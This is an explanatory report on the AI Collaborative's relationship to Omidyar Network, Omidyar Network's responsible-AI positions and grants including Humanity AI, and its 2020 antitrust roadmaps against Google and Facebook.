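# The AI Collaborative and Omidyar Network's Technology-Policy and Responsible-AI Funding

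## Is the AI Collaborative part of Omidyar Network?

Pierre Omidyar founded the online marketplace eBay in 1995. After eBay went public in 1998, he and his wife, Pam Omidyar, turned to philanthropy. They have given away more than $4 billion, according to *Pierre Omidyar*, a short biography on The Omidyar Group's website. They give through several separate organisations instead of one large foundation. These organisations, together called The Omidyar Group, include foundations, investment firms and a film and television studio.

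The AI Collaborative is separate from Omidyar Network, according to the Omidyar Group, which includes both organisations. Both work on artificial intelligence. Omidyar Network, founded in 2004, makes grants and investments and now concentrates on digital technology. The AI Collaborative, founded in 2023, promotes AI that people build or govern for broad public benefit. Journalists and directories have described the AI Collaborative as a branch of Omidyar Network or as something Omidyar Network paid to create, but the evidence for a founding payment does not support that claim.

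### Why the Omidyars use several organisations

The answer depends partly on American tax law, because Omidyar Network has both a private foundation and a limited liability company (LLC). A private foundation is exempt from most tax as a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, but it must use its money for charitable purposes and owes a penalty tax if it spends on lobbying. An LLC gets no exemption as a charity, but it can do most of what any business can, including buying shares in a start-up. The Associated Press described Omidyar Network in March 2026 as a blend of charitable grantmaking and for-profit investment. Stephen King, chief executive of Luminate, another Omidyar organisation with the same structure, called the arrangement a "dual chequebook" in an interview with the philanthropy magazine Alliance.

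Omidyar Network's charity, Omidyar Network Fund, has to publish a tax return. Its company has no duty to publish a comparable one, so the charity's figures cover only part of Omidyar Network's finances. In its *Form 990-PF* for 2024, the charity reported assets of $382 million and about $38 million in grants paid that year. It had no employees and paid its officers nothing, although Mike Kubzansky, then the chief executive, worked for it an average of 21 hours a week. The company presumably pays the people who run the charity. The Omidyar Group says Omidyar Network has committed more than $1.94 billion since its founding.

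But the Omidyars have gone well beyond the company and charity that would satisfy the tax code, and Luminate is the best documented case of why. Luminate, a foundation for governance and digital rights, spent more than a decade as Omidyar Network's Governance & Citizen Engagement initiative before becoming a separate organisation in 2018, according to Luminate's *Alumni*, a list of past grantees. Government Technology's *New Global Civic Tech Group Emerges from Omidyar Network* put the initiative's spending over the previous decade at roughly $320 million, across 240 groups in 18 countries. King's own figures were slightly lower, at $306 million and about 230 organisations.

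King told Alliance magazine that the programme began in a hopeful period, when its staff expected technology to open governments to scrutiny. Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's election, both in 2016, shook that expectation. The board, which included Pierre Omidyar, concluded that resisting authoritarian governments needed a separate organisation. There was also a practical motive, because Omidyar Network had offered more or less uniform grants and investments, while recipients were asking for help with management, campaigning and advocacy. King also wanted Luminate to speak up more on its issues. Stacy Donohue, Luminate's managing director, similarly told Government Technology that membership of Omidyar Network had brought visibility and support, but leaving it freed the team to take stronger positions.

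Both were executives promoting a launch, and they had little reason to discuss the drawbacks of a separation. Still, their explanation is plausible, and it fits how the wider group has divided its work. An older page by The Omidyar Group lists Omidyar Network's fields as education, emerging technology, financial inclusion, governance and citizen engagement, and property rights. Other members of the group now specialise in three of those fields: Luminate in governance, Flourish in finance and Imaginable Futures in education. Lobbying is another reason to set up a separate organisation. Humanity United, the Omidyars' foundation for peace and against forced labour, has a sister organisation, Humanity United Action, that campaigns for legislation.

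The Omidyar Group's organisations "operate independently", according to its page *What We Do*. *Who We Are* describes the founders as committed supporters who have left daily operations to others, with a separate board for each organisation. The tax return is partly consistent with this. Pam Omidyar sat on the Omidyar Network Fund's board in 2024, so she kept a vote, but she stayed out of management and gave the fund an average of 0.12 hours a week, or about six hours in the year. The older Omidyar Group page, however, also offers members governance and guidance, incubation, strategic frameworks, and help with communications and policy. Members also continue to cooperate after a separation. When Luminate set up Reset, a programme on the internet and democracy, it promised in *Resetting the internet for democracy* to work closely with colleagues at Omidyar Network and Democracy Fund, another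 group member.

"Independent" therefore means having a separate board and leadership, though the two organizations can still have the same founders, share services, or run joint projects.

### How the AI Collaborative began

The AI Collaborative was formed differently from Luminate. Martin Tisné, previously a vice president of Luminate, became its chief executive in November 2023, according to the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French research institute. That year he spoke on AI governance at the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. *Martin Tisné*, the forum's biography of him, describes the AI Collaborative as "an initiative of The Omidyar Group". Its purpose at the time was to help regulate AI according to democratic values and principles and to give the public a voice in the rules.

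That wording connects the AI Collaborative directly to the group, with no Omidyar Network programme in between. Luminate, which was once part of Omidyar Network, had a portfolio of about 230 organisations when it left. The AI Collaborative appears to have started without an existing portfolio, but with a chief executive from Luminate. Its link to Omidyar Network is therefore indirect, through a person rather than a programme or a budget.

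The Omidyar Group's website has listed the AI Collaborative in two different ways. In 2025, *Initiatives & Grants* listed it alongside a $100 million gift to Tufts University and a fellowship at the Santa Fe Institute. An earlier page on the group's main organisations included Omidyar Network and Luminate but not the AI Collaborative. By 2026, *What We Do* had a single alphabetical list of sixteen organisations, which gave Omidyar Network, Luminate and "The Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest" equal standing.

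Honolulu Civil Beat, the Hawaii Leadership Forum and the Public First Law Center also moved from the list of initiatives to the list of organisations, so the group may have merged the two lists when it redesigned the site, rather than promoted the AI Collaborative from project to full member. Neither version of the site places the AI Collaborative under Omidyar Network.

### A new name and a wider purpose

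The Collaborative for AI in the Public Interest is almost certainly the same organisation as the AI Collaborative. The 2026 list has no other entry for an AI organisation, and the new name closely follows the slogan "Advancing AI in the public interest". Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Collaborative* (2025), an entry in a directory of public-interest technology projects, lists that slogan next to the old name and the web address collaborative.ai.

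Another link is a trade mark application that a company called AI Collaborative Limited made on 9 July 2026 to register the words "The Collaborative" in Britain, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/030* (2026). The company has the old name and is seeking rights in the main word of the new one. The application covers grants for research and policy, philanthropic donations, and advice on AI regulation, which are typical work for an AI philanthropy. The journal entry does not mention the Omidyars, so the connection rests on the name, the services and the timing. Spelling is a small further hint, because the group uses the American "organizations" across its site but the entry for the Collaborative has "organisation" and "mobilise", perhaps because someone in a British or European office supplied the text.

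The organisation's purpose changed more than its name. In The Omidyar Group's 2025 description, its whole purpose is to help regulate AI democratically and make sure the public is heard. In the group's 2026 description, it works with civil society, governments, other philanthropies and the private sector to "build, govern, and advance" AI in the public interest. Governing AI is now one of several tasks. Building AI is a new aim, and so is working with companies, which the 2025 description did not mention. The organisation also now aims to "mobilise focus and funding", which includes raising money from others.

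The group gives no reason for the revision. Its practice probably changed before its wording did. By February 2025 the AI Collaborative was already helping to fund building work through Current AI, an international partnership that pays for public datasets and open AI tools, and the older description was still on the group's site that year.

### Two common confusions

The AI Collaborative is part of the Omidyar Group, not Omidyar Network, according to the group's own listings and the biography from the Paris forum. *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025), a Fortune article about the launch of Current AI, mistakenly describes it as part of "eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy, the Omidyar Network" and later calls it "the Omidyar Network's AI Collaborative". Kahn had interviewed Tisné, but the article does not attribute the description to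 Tisné or anyone else. The mistake is easy to make because Omidyar Network is by far the older and better known of the two, and "Network" sounds like the name of an umbrella organization.

The reverse error also occurs. In a 2026 grant announcement, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies and civil society together, gave Michele Jawando's title as "CEO of Omidyar Group". Jawando is chief executive of Omidyar Network, which announced her as Kubzansky's successor.

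The second confusion is about money. InfluenceWatch is an online directory of advocacy groups and their funders, published by the Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank. Its entry *AI Collaborative* states that the organisation began in December 2023 with a $30 million endowment from Omidyar Network, and cites only a press release of 5 December 2023 for this.

In that release, Omidyar Network (2023) announced an initial $30 million for outside organisations working on generative AI. The release does not mention the AI Collaborative or describe an endowment. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported the same $30 million as Omidyar Network's contribution to a wider effort by ten foundations, which Vice President Kamala Harris had announced the month before.

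The dates do not fit either, since Tisné was already chief executive in November. Because the InfluenceWatch entry treats the two organisations as one, it also credits the AI Collaborative with Omidyar Network's grantees, including the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. It says that the AI Collaborative and Humane Intelligence, an AI auditing nonprofit, jointly launched the Collective Intelligence Project. In the release, Humane Intelligence and the Collective Intelligence Project are two recipients of Omidyar Network's support. Unlike Fortune, InfluenceWatch correctly gives the parent organisation as the Omidyar Group.

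This removes the only evidence InfluenceWatch offers for the claim, though it doesn't prove that Omidyar Network has never paid the AI Collaborative.

### Legal form and money

Far less is public about the AI Collaborative's finances than about Omidyar Network's. The best clue to its legal form is the trade mark application. "Limited" in the applicant's name indicates a company with limited liability, and a London law firm filed the application, which suggests the company is British. It could be a charity or an ordinary business, since many British charities are also limited companies. If it is British, it has to file annual accounts with Companies House, the national register, and those would be the natural place to look for a budget. The Civic Tech Field Guide classes the AI Collaborative as an American nonprofit. It could have both a British company and an American nonprofit, since Omidyar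 organisations often consist of more than one legal body.

The Omidyar Group does not give a budget or a source of funds in its descriptions of the AI Collaborative. The Collaborative clearly has money to commit, because Kahn's article names it among the funders behind Current AI's initial $400 million, though the article does not break the total down by donor. Its money most likely comes from the Omidyars, directly or through one of their companies, and such payments would not appear in any charity's tax return.

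Omidyar Network's charity, the Omidyar Network Fund, is the only possible funder whose financial records are public. Its 2024 return states that it did not own a controlled entity at any time that year, so the AI Collaborative was not its subsidiary. A company could still have qualified for a grant, because the fund reported making grants to organisations that are not public charities, under the extra supervision that US law requires. The $38 million total does not identify the recipients. Identifying them would require the return's itemised schedule of grants and, for 2023 and 2025, the returns for those years.

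The Civic Tech Field Guide lists the AI Collaborative at 1991 Broadway Street, Suite 200, in Redwood City, California. The directory's *Omidyar Responsible AI funding* (2023) gives the same address for Omidyar Network's $30 million programme, and the Omidyar Network Fund uses it on its tax return. The address is therefore certainly Omidyar Network's, but the evidence that the AI Collaborative uses it is second-hand, and an editor who assumed the two were one organisation could have copied it across. If the listing is correct, it suggests shared administration, which would be unremarkable in a group that offers its members common services and would not show that one organisation owns or funds the other.

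## What has Omidyar Network argued and funded on responsible technology and AI?

Omidyar Network's position on AI has changed little since 2017. It argues that too few people decide how companies build and use AI, and that the public should have more say. It calls for wider participation, stronger regulation, more competition and a voice for workers. It has pursued these goals mostly through grants to nonprofits, but it has also bought shares in Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models.

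### From an ethics fund to a vision for technology

In January 2017 Omidyar Network gave $10 million to a new research fund, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman gave the same amount, and three smaller donors brought the total to $27 million, according to Johnson's *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics* (2017). The MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center anchored the fund and were to have seats on its board, so Omidyar Network did not control the money alone. The donors thought engineers and corporations should not shape AI by themselves, and wanted social scientists, philosophers, faith leaders and policymakers to help.

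Omidyar Network had no separate AI programme at the time. It still organised its work by field, and Luminate and several other teams had not yet left. According to its own account of its history, from 2019 it worked on three broad subjects: technology, the economy and "belonging", meaning whether people of all backgrounds feel part of society.

Omidyar Network set out its thinking on technology most fully in *Our Vision for a Responsible Tech Future*, a 2022 position paper. Its central claim is that a society should decide democratically what it wants to be, then steer digital technology towards that goal. Omidyar Network presented this partly as a lesson from its own record. It had invested more than $750 million in technology start-ups since 2004 and concluded that successful companies alone do not change how an economy or a society works.

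The paper covers everything from cloud computing to cryptocurrency, with AI as one technology among many. Digital products spread faster than earlier inventions, cost almost nothing to copy and are hard for outsiders to inspect. Still, Omidyar Network rejected the idea that this puts them beyond control, because governments and professions had already built rules for nuclear power, medicine and broadcasting. It proposed six changes:

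- **Inclusive participation.** Men hold 80% of executive posts in American technology companies, and Black founders receive 1.2% of venture capital. Omidyar Network argued that people from a narrow group make daily trade-offs between features, privacy and security, and often favour the company over its users.
- **Stronger ethics and greater transparency.** Developers should ask whether to build a product before they build it. Companies should share anonymised data with qualified researchers, and AI systems may need something like an aircraft's flight recorder.
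- **New paradigms.** Companies should answer to workers and the public as well as shareholders. They should also stop treating personal data as property that a user signs away with one click, since anyone who refuses is shut out of much of modern life.
- **Meaningful oversight.** Regulators need more expertise and more tools, including litigation, taxes, technical standards and public alternatives to private services.
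- **Expansive innovation.** Investors should pay for a wider range of companies, because the usual model of venture finance rewards rapid growth at almost any cost.
- **Empowered consumers and responsive makers.** Users should be able to demand better products, and the people who design them should respond.

Omidyar Network's most developed argument is for oversight. The organization denied that regulation and innovation are opposites, citing financial technology, which attracts heavy investment in a tightly regulated sector, and the mRNA Covid vaccines, which companies developed in under nine months. These examples refute the claim that regulation always prevents innovation, but they do not show how much a particular rule would reduce innovation, which is usually what legislators disagree about.

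A better argument is that large companies already regulate technology privately. Apple and Alphabet set the terms of their app stores, and Uber and Lyft decide what drivers earn. So the choice is between rules that companies write for themselves and rules that voters can change. Omidyar Network also conceded that governments sometimes regulate badly, citing environmental laws that people use to block new housing.

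Some of its evidence is weaker. It compared the combined market value of the five largest technology companies, almost $8.5 trillion in August 2022, with the economies of Germany and Japan. The companies were enormous, but this comparison exaggerates their size because market value is the price of owning a company and all its expected profits, while the size of an economy is one year's output.

### The 2023 paper on generative AI

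Omidyar Network published *Bending Generative AI’s Trajectory Toward a Responsible Technology Future* in September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT. The paper is much shorter and more urgent. In it, Omidyar Network warned that society had two to three years before AI models became too sophisticated and too deeply embedded in daily life for anyone to track, audit or inspect them.

It cited no study for that estimate, only "most accounts", although it had consulted hundreds of executives, researchers, activists and lawmakers. By that estimate, the period ended by September 2026. That month Humanity AI, a coalition that Omidyar Network co-chairs, invited proposals for auditing AI systems, so its members evidently still considered audits worth funding.

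The strategy had three principles. Omidyar Network wanted many kinds of people to help design and monitor generative AI, because it expected the harms to fall hardest on communities of colour, young people and poorer countries. It wanted AI to extend what people can do without replacing whole occupations, and it wanted workers to share in any productivity gains. It also called for regulation before harms became widespread, arguing that lawmakers had spent years trying to repair the damage from earlier digital products.

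In practice, this meant legislation that would make companies liable for severe harms and give injured people a remedy. Omidyar Network promised to help nonprofits develop methods for auditing AI and to support open-source tools and "public options" (government-provided AI services that serve as an alternative to private ones). It also said it would invest in companies through its for-profit arm.

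The paper names current harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, alongside extreme ones such as bioweapons. When Omidyar Network announced its grants three months later, it gave much more attention to the current harms.

### How Omidyar Network divided the $30 million

The grants followed a joint pledge by ten foundations on 1 November 2023 to give more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest, according to Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023). The ten included the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, Open Society Foundations and Democracy Fund. They adopted five priorities that Vice President Kamala Harris had named: democracy and rights, innovation for public benefit, workers, transparency, and international rules.

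Each foundation kept its money separate but agreed to coordinate its grants with the others. They cited work already under way as examples of the pledge, so some of the $200 million may not have been new funding.

Omidyar Network was the first of the ten to announce spending. Its $30 million programme had three aims, and Omidyar Network named these organisations and tasks:

| Aim | Recipient | Task |
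|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Humane Intelligence | Expand its audits and evaluations of AI, and develop shared resources for others |
| Inclusion | Collective Intelligence Project | Hold "AI Alignment Assemblies", where a wide range of people discuss how to govern AI |
| Competition | AI Now Institute | Research oversight of AI and the concentration of power in the technology industry |
| Competition | Economic Security Project Action, with the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | Draft proposals for governing AI, including public options |
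| Workers | AFL-CIO Technology Institute | Bring workers' experiences to Congress and state legislatures, and train workers |

Humane Intelligence had already used some seed money from Omidyar Network to design red-teaming exercises, in which participants try to make an AI system misbehave. The announcement does not include any grant amounts.

Omidyar Network also planned to invest in private venture capital funds that would back companies using generative AI for medical diagnosis, chip design, electric-vehicle batteries and data analysis for small businesses. It listed these investments under competition, presumably because new companies could become alternatives to the dominant ones, but it did not explain how funding a battery company, for example, would weaken the largest AI developers. The $30 million budget covered both grants and investments, so the grants alone came to less, but Omidyar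 Network did not say how the money was divided.

Omidyar Network commissioned focus groups that autumn from FGS Global, a communications consultancy, to choose its priorities. Axios' *Philanthropists offer $30M for more inclusive AI* reports that participants ranked immediate harms such as racial bias, deepfakes and the misuse of creative work above existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Axios did not report how many people took part or how FGS Global chose them. Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion, and they cannot show how likely a catastrophe is. The ranking is consistent with the grants, none of which went to work specifically on catastrophic risks.

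### Technology becomes the whole programme

In July 2024, Omidyar Network announced that it would drop its separate work on the economy and belonging and concentrate on technology (Omidyar Network, 2024). Generative AI was the main reason. Omidyar Network believed the rules and habits around it were still unsettled and the chance to influence them would not last.

Some existing grantees no longer fitted after the change, and Omidyar Network set aside a quarter of its 2025 programme budget for final grants that they could spend as they chose. It continued some of its earlier work with a focus on technology, for example by helping workers bargain over new software. It also revived its direct investment in technology companies, which it had scaled back after 2018.

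According to Omidyar Network's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the new strategy would concentrate on the United States, with some attention to European regulation, and would not fund robotics, cryptocurrency or the use of technology in particular fields such as health care and education. The health care exclusion has not been strict, since the Associated Press reported in 2026 that Omidyar Network funds AI researchers who want to improve health care.

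Much of the present work falls under two headings. Under "Governance of Tech", Omidyar Network pays for policy research and campaigns on online safety, workers' rights, public computing infrastructure and competition, including support for antitrust enforcement. Under "Business of Tech", it tries to change how companies and their investors behave. Omidyar Network describes four kinds of work in the business programme:

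- It invests in start-ups that it considers responsible, and advises their founders on long-term growth.
- It encourages other investors to put more money into such companies and to press for better management of AI's risks.
- It supports unions and advocacy groups that want to negotiate over how employers introduce AI.
- It pays for training, business incubators and new investment models to widen the range of people who found, fund and govern technology companies.

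These proposals rest on the view that regulation alone will not produce better products. Companies respond to the people who finance them, so Omidyar Network wants to invest in them and persuade other investors to use the same influence. Its influence depends on how much of a company it owns. A small shareholder can seldom force a large AI developer to change, although several acting together may at least get it to listen.

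The best-known example is Anthropic. Kubzansky, then chief executive, said Omidyar Network bought shares because of the company's commitment to transparency, accountability and safety. He also led a group of philanthropies that invested in Anthropic in 2024, according to the Milken Institute's short biography, *Mike Kubzansky*.

The investment creates a conflict of interest. Omidyar Network gains financially if Anthropic grows, yet it also funds groups such as the AI Now Institute that want to limit the power of leading AI companies. Even so, its public positions have so far favoured regulation. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Omidyar Network (2025) welcomed the support for open-source models and public research but rejected the plan's premise that regulation stifles innovation. In December, Omidyar Network (2025) condemned President Trump's order against state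 AI laws. In that statement, Kubzansky spoke as an investor and accepted that inconsistent rules create risks for companies, but denied that overriding the states was the answer.

### A new chief executive

Michele Jawando succeeded Kubzansky in spring 2026. Jawando is a civil rights lawyer who had worked for two Democratic members of Congress, at Google and at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Jawando joined Omidyar Network in 2021 to run its programmes, became president in 2025 and helped design the current strategy. Omidyar Network (2026) presented the change as a planned succession. Kubzansky left to start a new organisation that will try to direct AI investment towards the public good.

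The appointment suggests more continuity than change. Jawando told the Associated Press that Omidyar Network would do more to consult people whom technology companies overlook, influence state legislatures and support research with everyday benefits. One partner, the Model Alliance, had championed a New York law that requires fashion workers' consent before anyone makes a digital replica of them. Jawando also wanted to identify good models for data centres, judged by their carbon emissions and dealings with local residents. The Associated Press disclosed in the article that it receives money from Omidyar Network for its coverage of AI.

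Omidyar Network has also made children a priority. In July 2026, Jawando appeared in PBS News Hour's *The debate over how to protect children as AI use grows* (2026) to discuss the organization's new approach to children's use of AI.

### Humanity AI and its $500 million

Omidyar Network's largest joint project is Humanity AI, which it co-chairs with the MacArthur Foundation. Ten foundations launched it in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). Six of them, including both co-chairs, had joined the 2023 pledge. The other four were the Doris Duke, Lumina and Mellon foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. Kubzansky credited Jawando with bringing in several funders that had done little on AI, including Doris Duke and Lumina.

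The $500 million is a pledge, and most of it may never go into a shared fund. Members give in two ways. In "aligned grantmaking", each foundation makes its own grants on the coalition's five subjects: labour and the economy, the humanities, security, democracy, and education. One example is the $10 million that the MacArthur Foundation announced in *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. The other way is through a pooled fund, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages money for donors, holds and distributes for the group. The launch announcement does not give each member's share, so readers cannot tell from these totals how much Omidyar Network itself has promised or paid.

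The pooled fund made its first awards in May 2026. The headline figure was more than $18 million, but only $8 million of that went to named projects and other first-round recipients. The remaining $10 million was a reserve for a later competition. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists seven recipients of $500,000 each:

- AI Now Institute, for research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government
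- Council on Foreign Relations, for policy ideas and public discussion
- Partnership on AI, for joint research by companies and nonprofits
- TechEquity, for holding technology companies accountable for economic harm
- Kinfolk Tech, for art and technology about collective memory
- Pulitzer Center, for training and connecting journalists who cover AI
- Student Defense, for guidance to colleges, especially those with few resources

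Another $3 million went to AI Civics, in which the research institute Data & Society and the Digital Public Library of America will hold community discussions in libraries. These awards total $6.5 million. If the $8 million includes AI Civics, as the headline total implies, about $1.5 million went to recipients not named in the announcement.

The pooled fund had awarded $8 million by then, or 1.6% of the $500 million pledge. The members may have spent more towards the pledge, because aligned grants also count.

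The competition opened on 10 September 2026. Humanity AI (2026) called it a $10 million open call, but it had already counted that $10 million in May, so the total across the two announcements is still about $18 million, not $28 million. When applications opened, the money was in the pool but no one had received it.

The call is for projects in which the people AI affects set the agenda, such as teachers who write rules for their schools or workers who oppose AI surveillance. It covers education, labour and the arts, but not security or democracy. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million and can last three years, according to Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026). Projects that use AI models get priority if the models are open, so that anyone can download and adapt them. Humanity AI excluded projects that mainly teach people to use AI tools, promote those tools or conduct research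 without community action. Applications closed on 21 October.

### Is the funding partisan?

Conservative critics say that Omidyar Network's AI grants serve the political left. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2023), a conservative news service, called Pierre Omidyar a "left-wing megadonor" and described the $30 million as a collaboration with the Biden White House on objectives that Harris had chosen. It also accused Omidyar organisations of supporting censorship, citing a $130,000 grant from Democracy Fund for a portal to report election misinformation and more than $400,000 from Omidyar Network to Accountable Tech, a group that urged advertisers to leave Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. InfluenceWatch labels the AI Collaborative "left-of-center", and its page *Michele Jawando* calls her a "left-wing activist".

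Omidyar Network leans left politically. Even the Associated Press, which it helps to fund, calls it "left-leaning". Jawando's political career was entirely on the Democratic side, one of the first AI grants went to the research arm of a union federation, and Omidyar Network publicly praised Harris's leadership.

The claim that the White House set Omidyar Network's agenda is much weaker. Omidyar Network published its positions on participation, jobs and regulation in September 2023, before Harris announced the joint pledge, and most of them appear in the 2022 paper. Part of the censorship charge concerns a grant from Democracy Fund, which is a separate Omidyar organisation, so that grant is not evidence about Omidyar Network. Omidyar Network did fund Accountable Tech, but the Daily Caller News Foundation did not show that this money paid for the Twitter campaign.

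Omidyar Network did not immediately answer the news service's request for comment. It says that technology affects everyone and that a small group should not control it. Omidyar Network's *Elevating Humanity, Evolving Technology* describes a "Big Tent" approach of seeking out different perspectives, and in *Governance of Tech* the organization promises to work "across ideological differences". It also defends competition there in terms many conservatives share, as a way to protect national security and keep America ahead in technology.

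Omidyar Network's partial welcome for the Trump administration's AI plan gives that claim some support, as does the Humanity AI grant to the Council on Foreign Relations, an establishment foreign-policy institute, though that grant was a joint decision. But a programme can include a wide range of participants without being politically neutral. Omidyar Network wants more regulation, stronger unions and a larger public role in AI, all positions closer to those of most Democrats than most Republicans.

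## How has Omidyar Network supported antitrust action against large technology companies?

Omidyar Network's best-known antitrust work is a pair of papers from 2020 that explained how the US government could bring monopoly cases against Google and Facebook. Officials were already investigating both companies when the papers came out. In 2025 the government won a ruling that Google illegally monopolised advertising technology, but lost at trial against Facebook's owner, Meta. Omidyar Network also funds advocacy groups, helps smaller technology companies speak to policymakers and publicly endorses policies.

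Monopoly itself is legal in the United States. To win a monopolisation case, the government must show that a company has market power, meaning that it can raise prices or shut out competitors without losing much business, and that it gained or kept this power through unlawful conduct instead of a better product. The outcome depends heavily on how the court defines the market, because a company with 90% of a narrow market may have only 20% of a broader one.

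A philanthropy can support antitrust cases by paying for legal and economic research or by funding groups that press for enforcement. It can also endorse bills that would change the law and introduce lawmakers to smaller companies, which know how a dominant company treats them but may have no lobbyists. Omidyar Network's research is much better documented than its other antitrust work.

### The 2020 roadmaps

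Omidyar Network published the Google paper on 18 May 2020 and the Facebook paper on 9 June. Fiona Scott Morton and David Dinielli wrote both. Scott Morton, a Yale economist, had been chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division. Dinielli, a lawyer who had also worked for the division, was a senior adviser at Omidyar Network. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group in Washington that Omidyar Network called a partner, contributed to the research.

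The news site TechCentral reported that the Google paper came out of a research project that Omidyar Network funded. Competition Policy International, an antitrust publication, named Pierre Omidyar as the funder of the Facebook paper. The evidence better supports Omidyar Network as the funder of both, since it published them and its adviser co-wrote them. Neither paper gives a budget.

Scott Morton and Dinielli had no access to the evidence American investigators were collecting. They relied mainly on a December 2019 interim report by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and assumed the facts in the United States would be similar.

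### The argument against Google

The Google paper is about the software that sells advertising space on websites. When someone opens a news article, the publisher's software offers the empty space for sale, an exchange runs an auction, and advertisers' software bids. All this happens almost instantly. In *Roadmap for a Digital Advertising Monopolization Case Against Google* (2020), Scott Morton and Dinielli argued that these tools form separate markets because none can do another's job, and that Google led in each of them:

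| Tool | What it does | Google's product | Google's estimated UK share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher ad server | Chooses which ad a website shows | DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP) | Over 90% |
| Exchange | Runs the auction | AdX | 40–60% |
| Demand-side platform | Bids for advertisers | Google Ads | 50–70% |

High market shares alone don't prove market power, so the paper adds financial evidence. Google earned a return of more than 40% on its capital in 2018, while the CMA estimated its cost of capital at about 9%. The paper also estimates that Google kept 40% of what advertisers spent through its tools. That estimate is weaker because it assumes that Google's fees were close to the CMA's average for the whole industry.

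They then asked why such profits had not attracted competitors. Most publishers use one ad server and find it hard to switch. Google has far more data about where people are and what they search for. It also keeps its fees obscure, and a new company cannot easily promise a lower price if customers don't know what they pay now.

The longest part of the paper describes twenty kinds of conduct. It starts with acquisitions, including DoubleClick in 2007 and AdMeld in 2011, which gave Google a place at every stage of an ad sale. Google then used its hold on search advertising to bring advertisers into its other tools. A new Google Ads account, for example, bought both search and display ads by default. Google also let advertisers buy YouTube ad space only through its own software.

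Because Google worked for both buyer and seller, it could profit from the gap between two auctions. Google Ads used to hold an internal auction among its advertisers, in which the winner paid the second-highest bid, for example $10. Google then entered that bid in a second auction against other exchanges, where the next-best offer might be only $5. The advertiser would still pay $10, the publisher would receive $5, and Google would keep the difference. The CMA was still investigating the practice.

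Scott Morton and Dinielli concluded that advertisers paid too much and publishers earned too little. As a result, publishers would spend less on content and consumers would pay more for advertised goods. In a 2018 case about American Express, the Supreme Court had ruled that a plaintiff suing a company that connects two groups of customers must prove harm to competition on both sides. Scott Morton and Dinielli prepared for this requirement by showing harm to both advertisers and publishers.

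Google told the CMA that it restricted access to YouTube and its data to protect users' privacy. The authors accepted that a full investigation might find good reasons for some of the conduct, but thought it implausible that the benefits outweighed the harm from all twenty practices together. They listed the usual remedies, from selling parts of the business to sharing data and making Google's tools work with competitors' products, but did not recommend one.

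### The argument against Facebook

In *Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook* (2020), Scott Morton and Dinielli argued that people join the social network their friends already use, so a market with several competitors can quickly "tip" to one. They argued that Facebook attracted early users partly by promising not to harvest their data, then quietly began to collect it while the market was tipping. The company later bought possible competitors, including Instagram and WhatsApp, and cut off outside apps that had become a threat.

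The authors calculated that Facebook and Instagram had 75% of the time people spent on social networks, and that no competitor had passed 5% in a decade. They expected little to change unless the government intervened. They again left remedies for later, but suggested that Facebook might have to let people on other networks connect with its users.

Competition Policy International also published a rebuttal, *An Analysis of the “Roadmap for an Antitrust Case Against Facebook”*. According to its abstract, the roadmap's facts are equally consistent with vigorous competition through innovation, and the roadmap omits facts that contradict the monopoly theory. Meta made market definition central to its defence, and the trial judge found that the company was not a monopoly.

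### Did the papers influence the government?

The papers reached people who could act on them. On the day the Google paper came out, Senator Blumenthal's office (2020) cited it in a letter to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Public Knowledge urged both agencies, the House Judiciary Committee and state attorneys general to fully consider the Facebook paper. Dinielli also drew on the Google paper in testimony to the Senate.

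But the Justice Department and state attorneys general had been investigating Google's advertising business since 2019, and TechCentral reported that the department was already drafting a lawsuit when the paper appeared. The FTC and 46 attorneys general were also investigating Facebook. The papers may have helped officials organise their arguments or given politicians a reason to press them, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

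Both the roadmap and the advertising lawsuit, which the Justice Department and several states filed in 2023, describe a company that controlled several stages of the same sale and wrote auction rules in its own favour. They also criticise "Last Look", which let Google's exchange see competing bids before it made its own.

The roadmap is broader than the government's case, covering search, video and the measurement of whether ads work. The government asked the court to make Google sell two publisher-side products, AdX and DFP, and challenged Google's power in search separately. The roadmap and the case would probably have had some similarities anyway, because both described the same company, and publishers had complained publicly about it for years.

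### Where the cases stand in late 2026

Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised advertising technology, but on 2 September 2026 she refused to break up the business. Montoya (2026) explained in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business* that Brinkema thought a sale would be too complex and might not find a buyer. She also accepted Google's argument that courts do not order sales for its main offence, unlawfully tying AdX and DFP together.

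Instead, Google must make AdX and DFP work with competing products, share auction data and stop favouring its own exchange when it bids on advertisers' behalf. The order lasts six years, rather than the fifteen the government had asked for. The court chose the milder remedies on the roadmap's list.

The Department of Justice (2026) called the result a "significant victory" and noted that Google had made several concessions during the case. But Macpherson (2026), policy director at Public Knowledge, wrote in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too* that Google's control of the market would continue. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that publishers have asked a New York judge not to let Google's appeal delay their own trial against the company.

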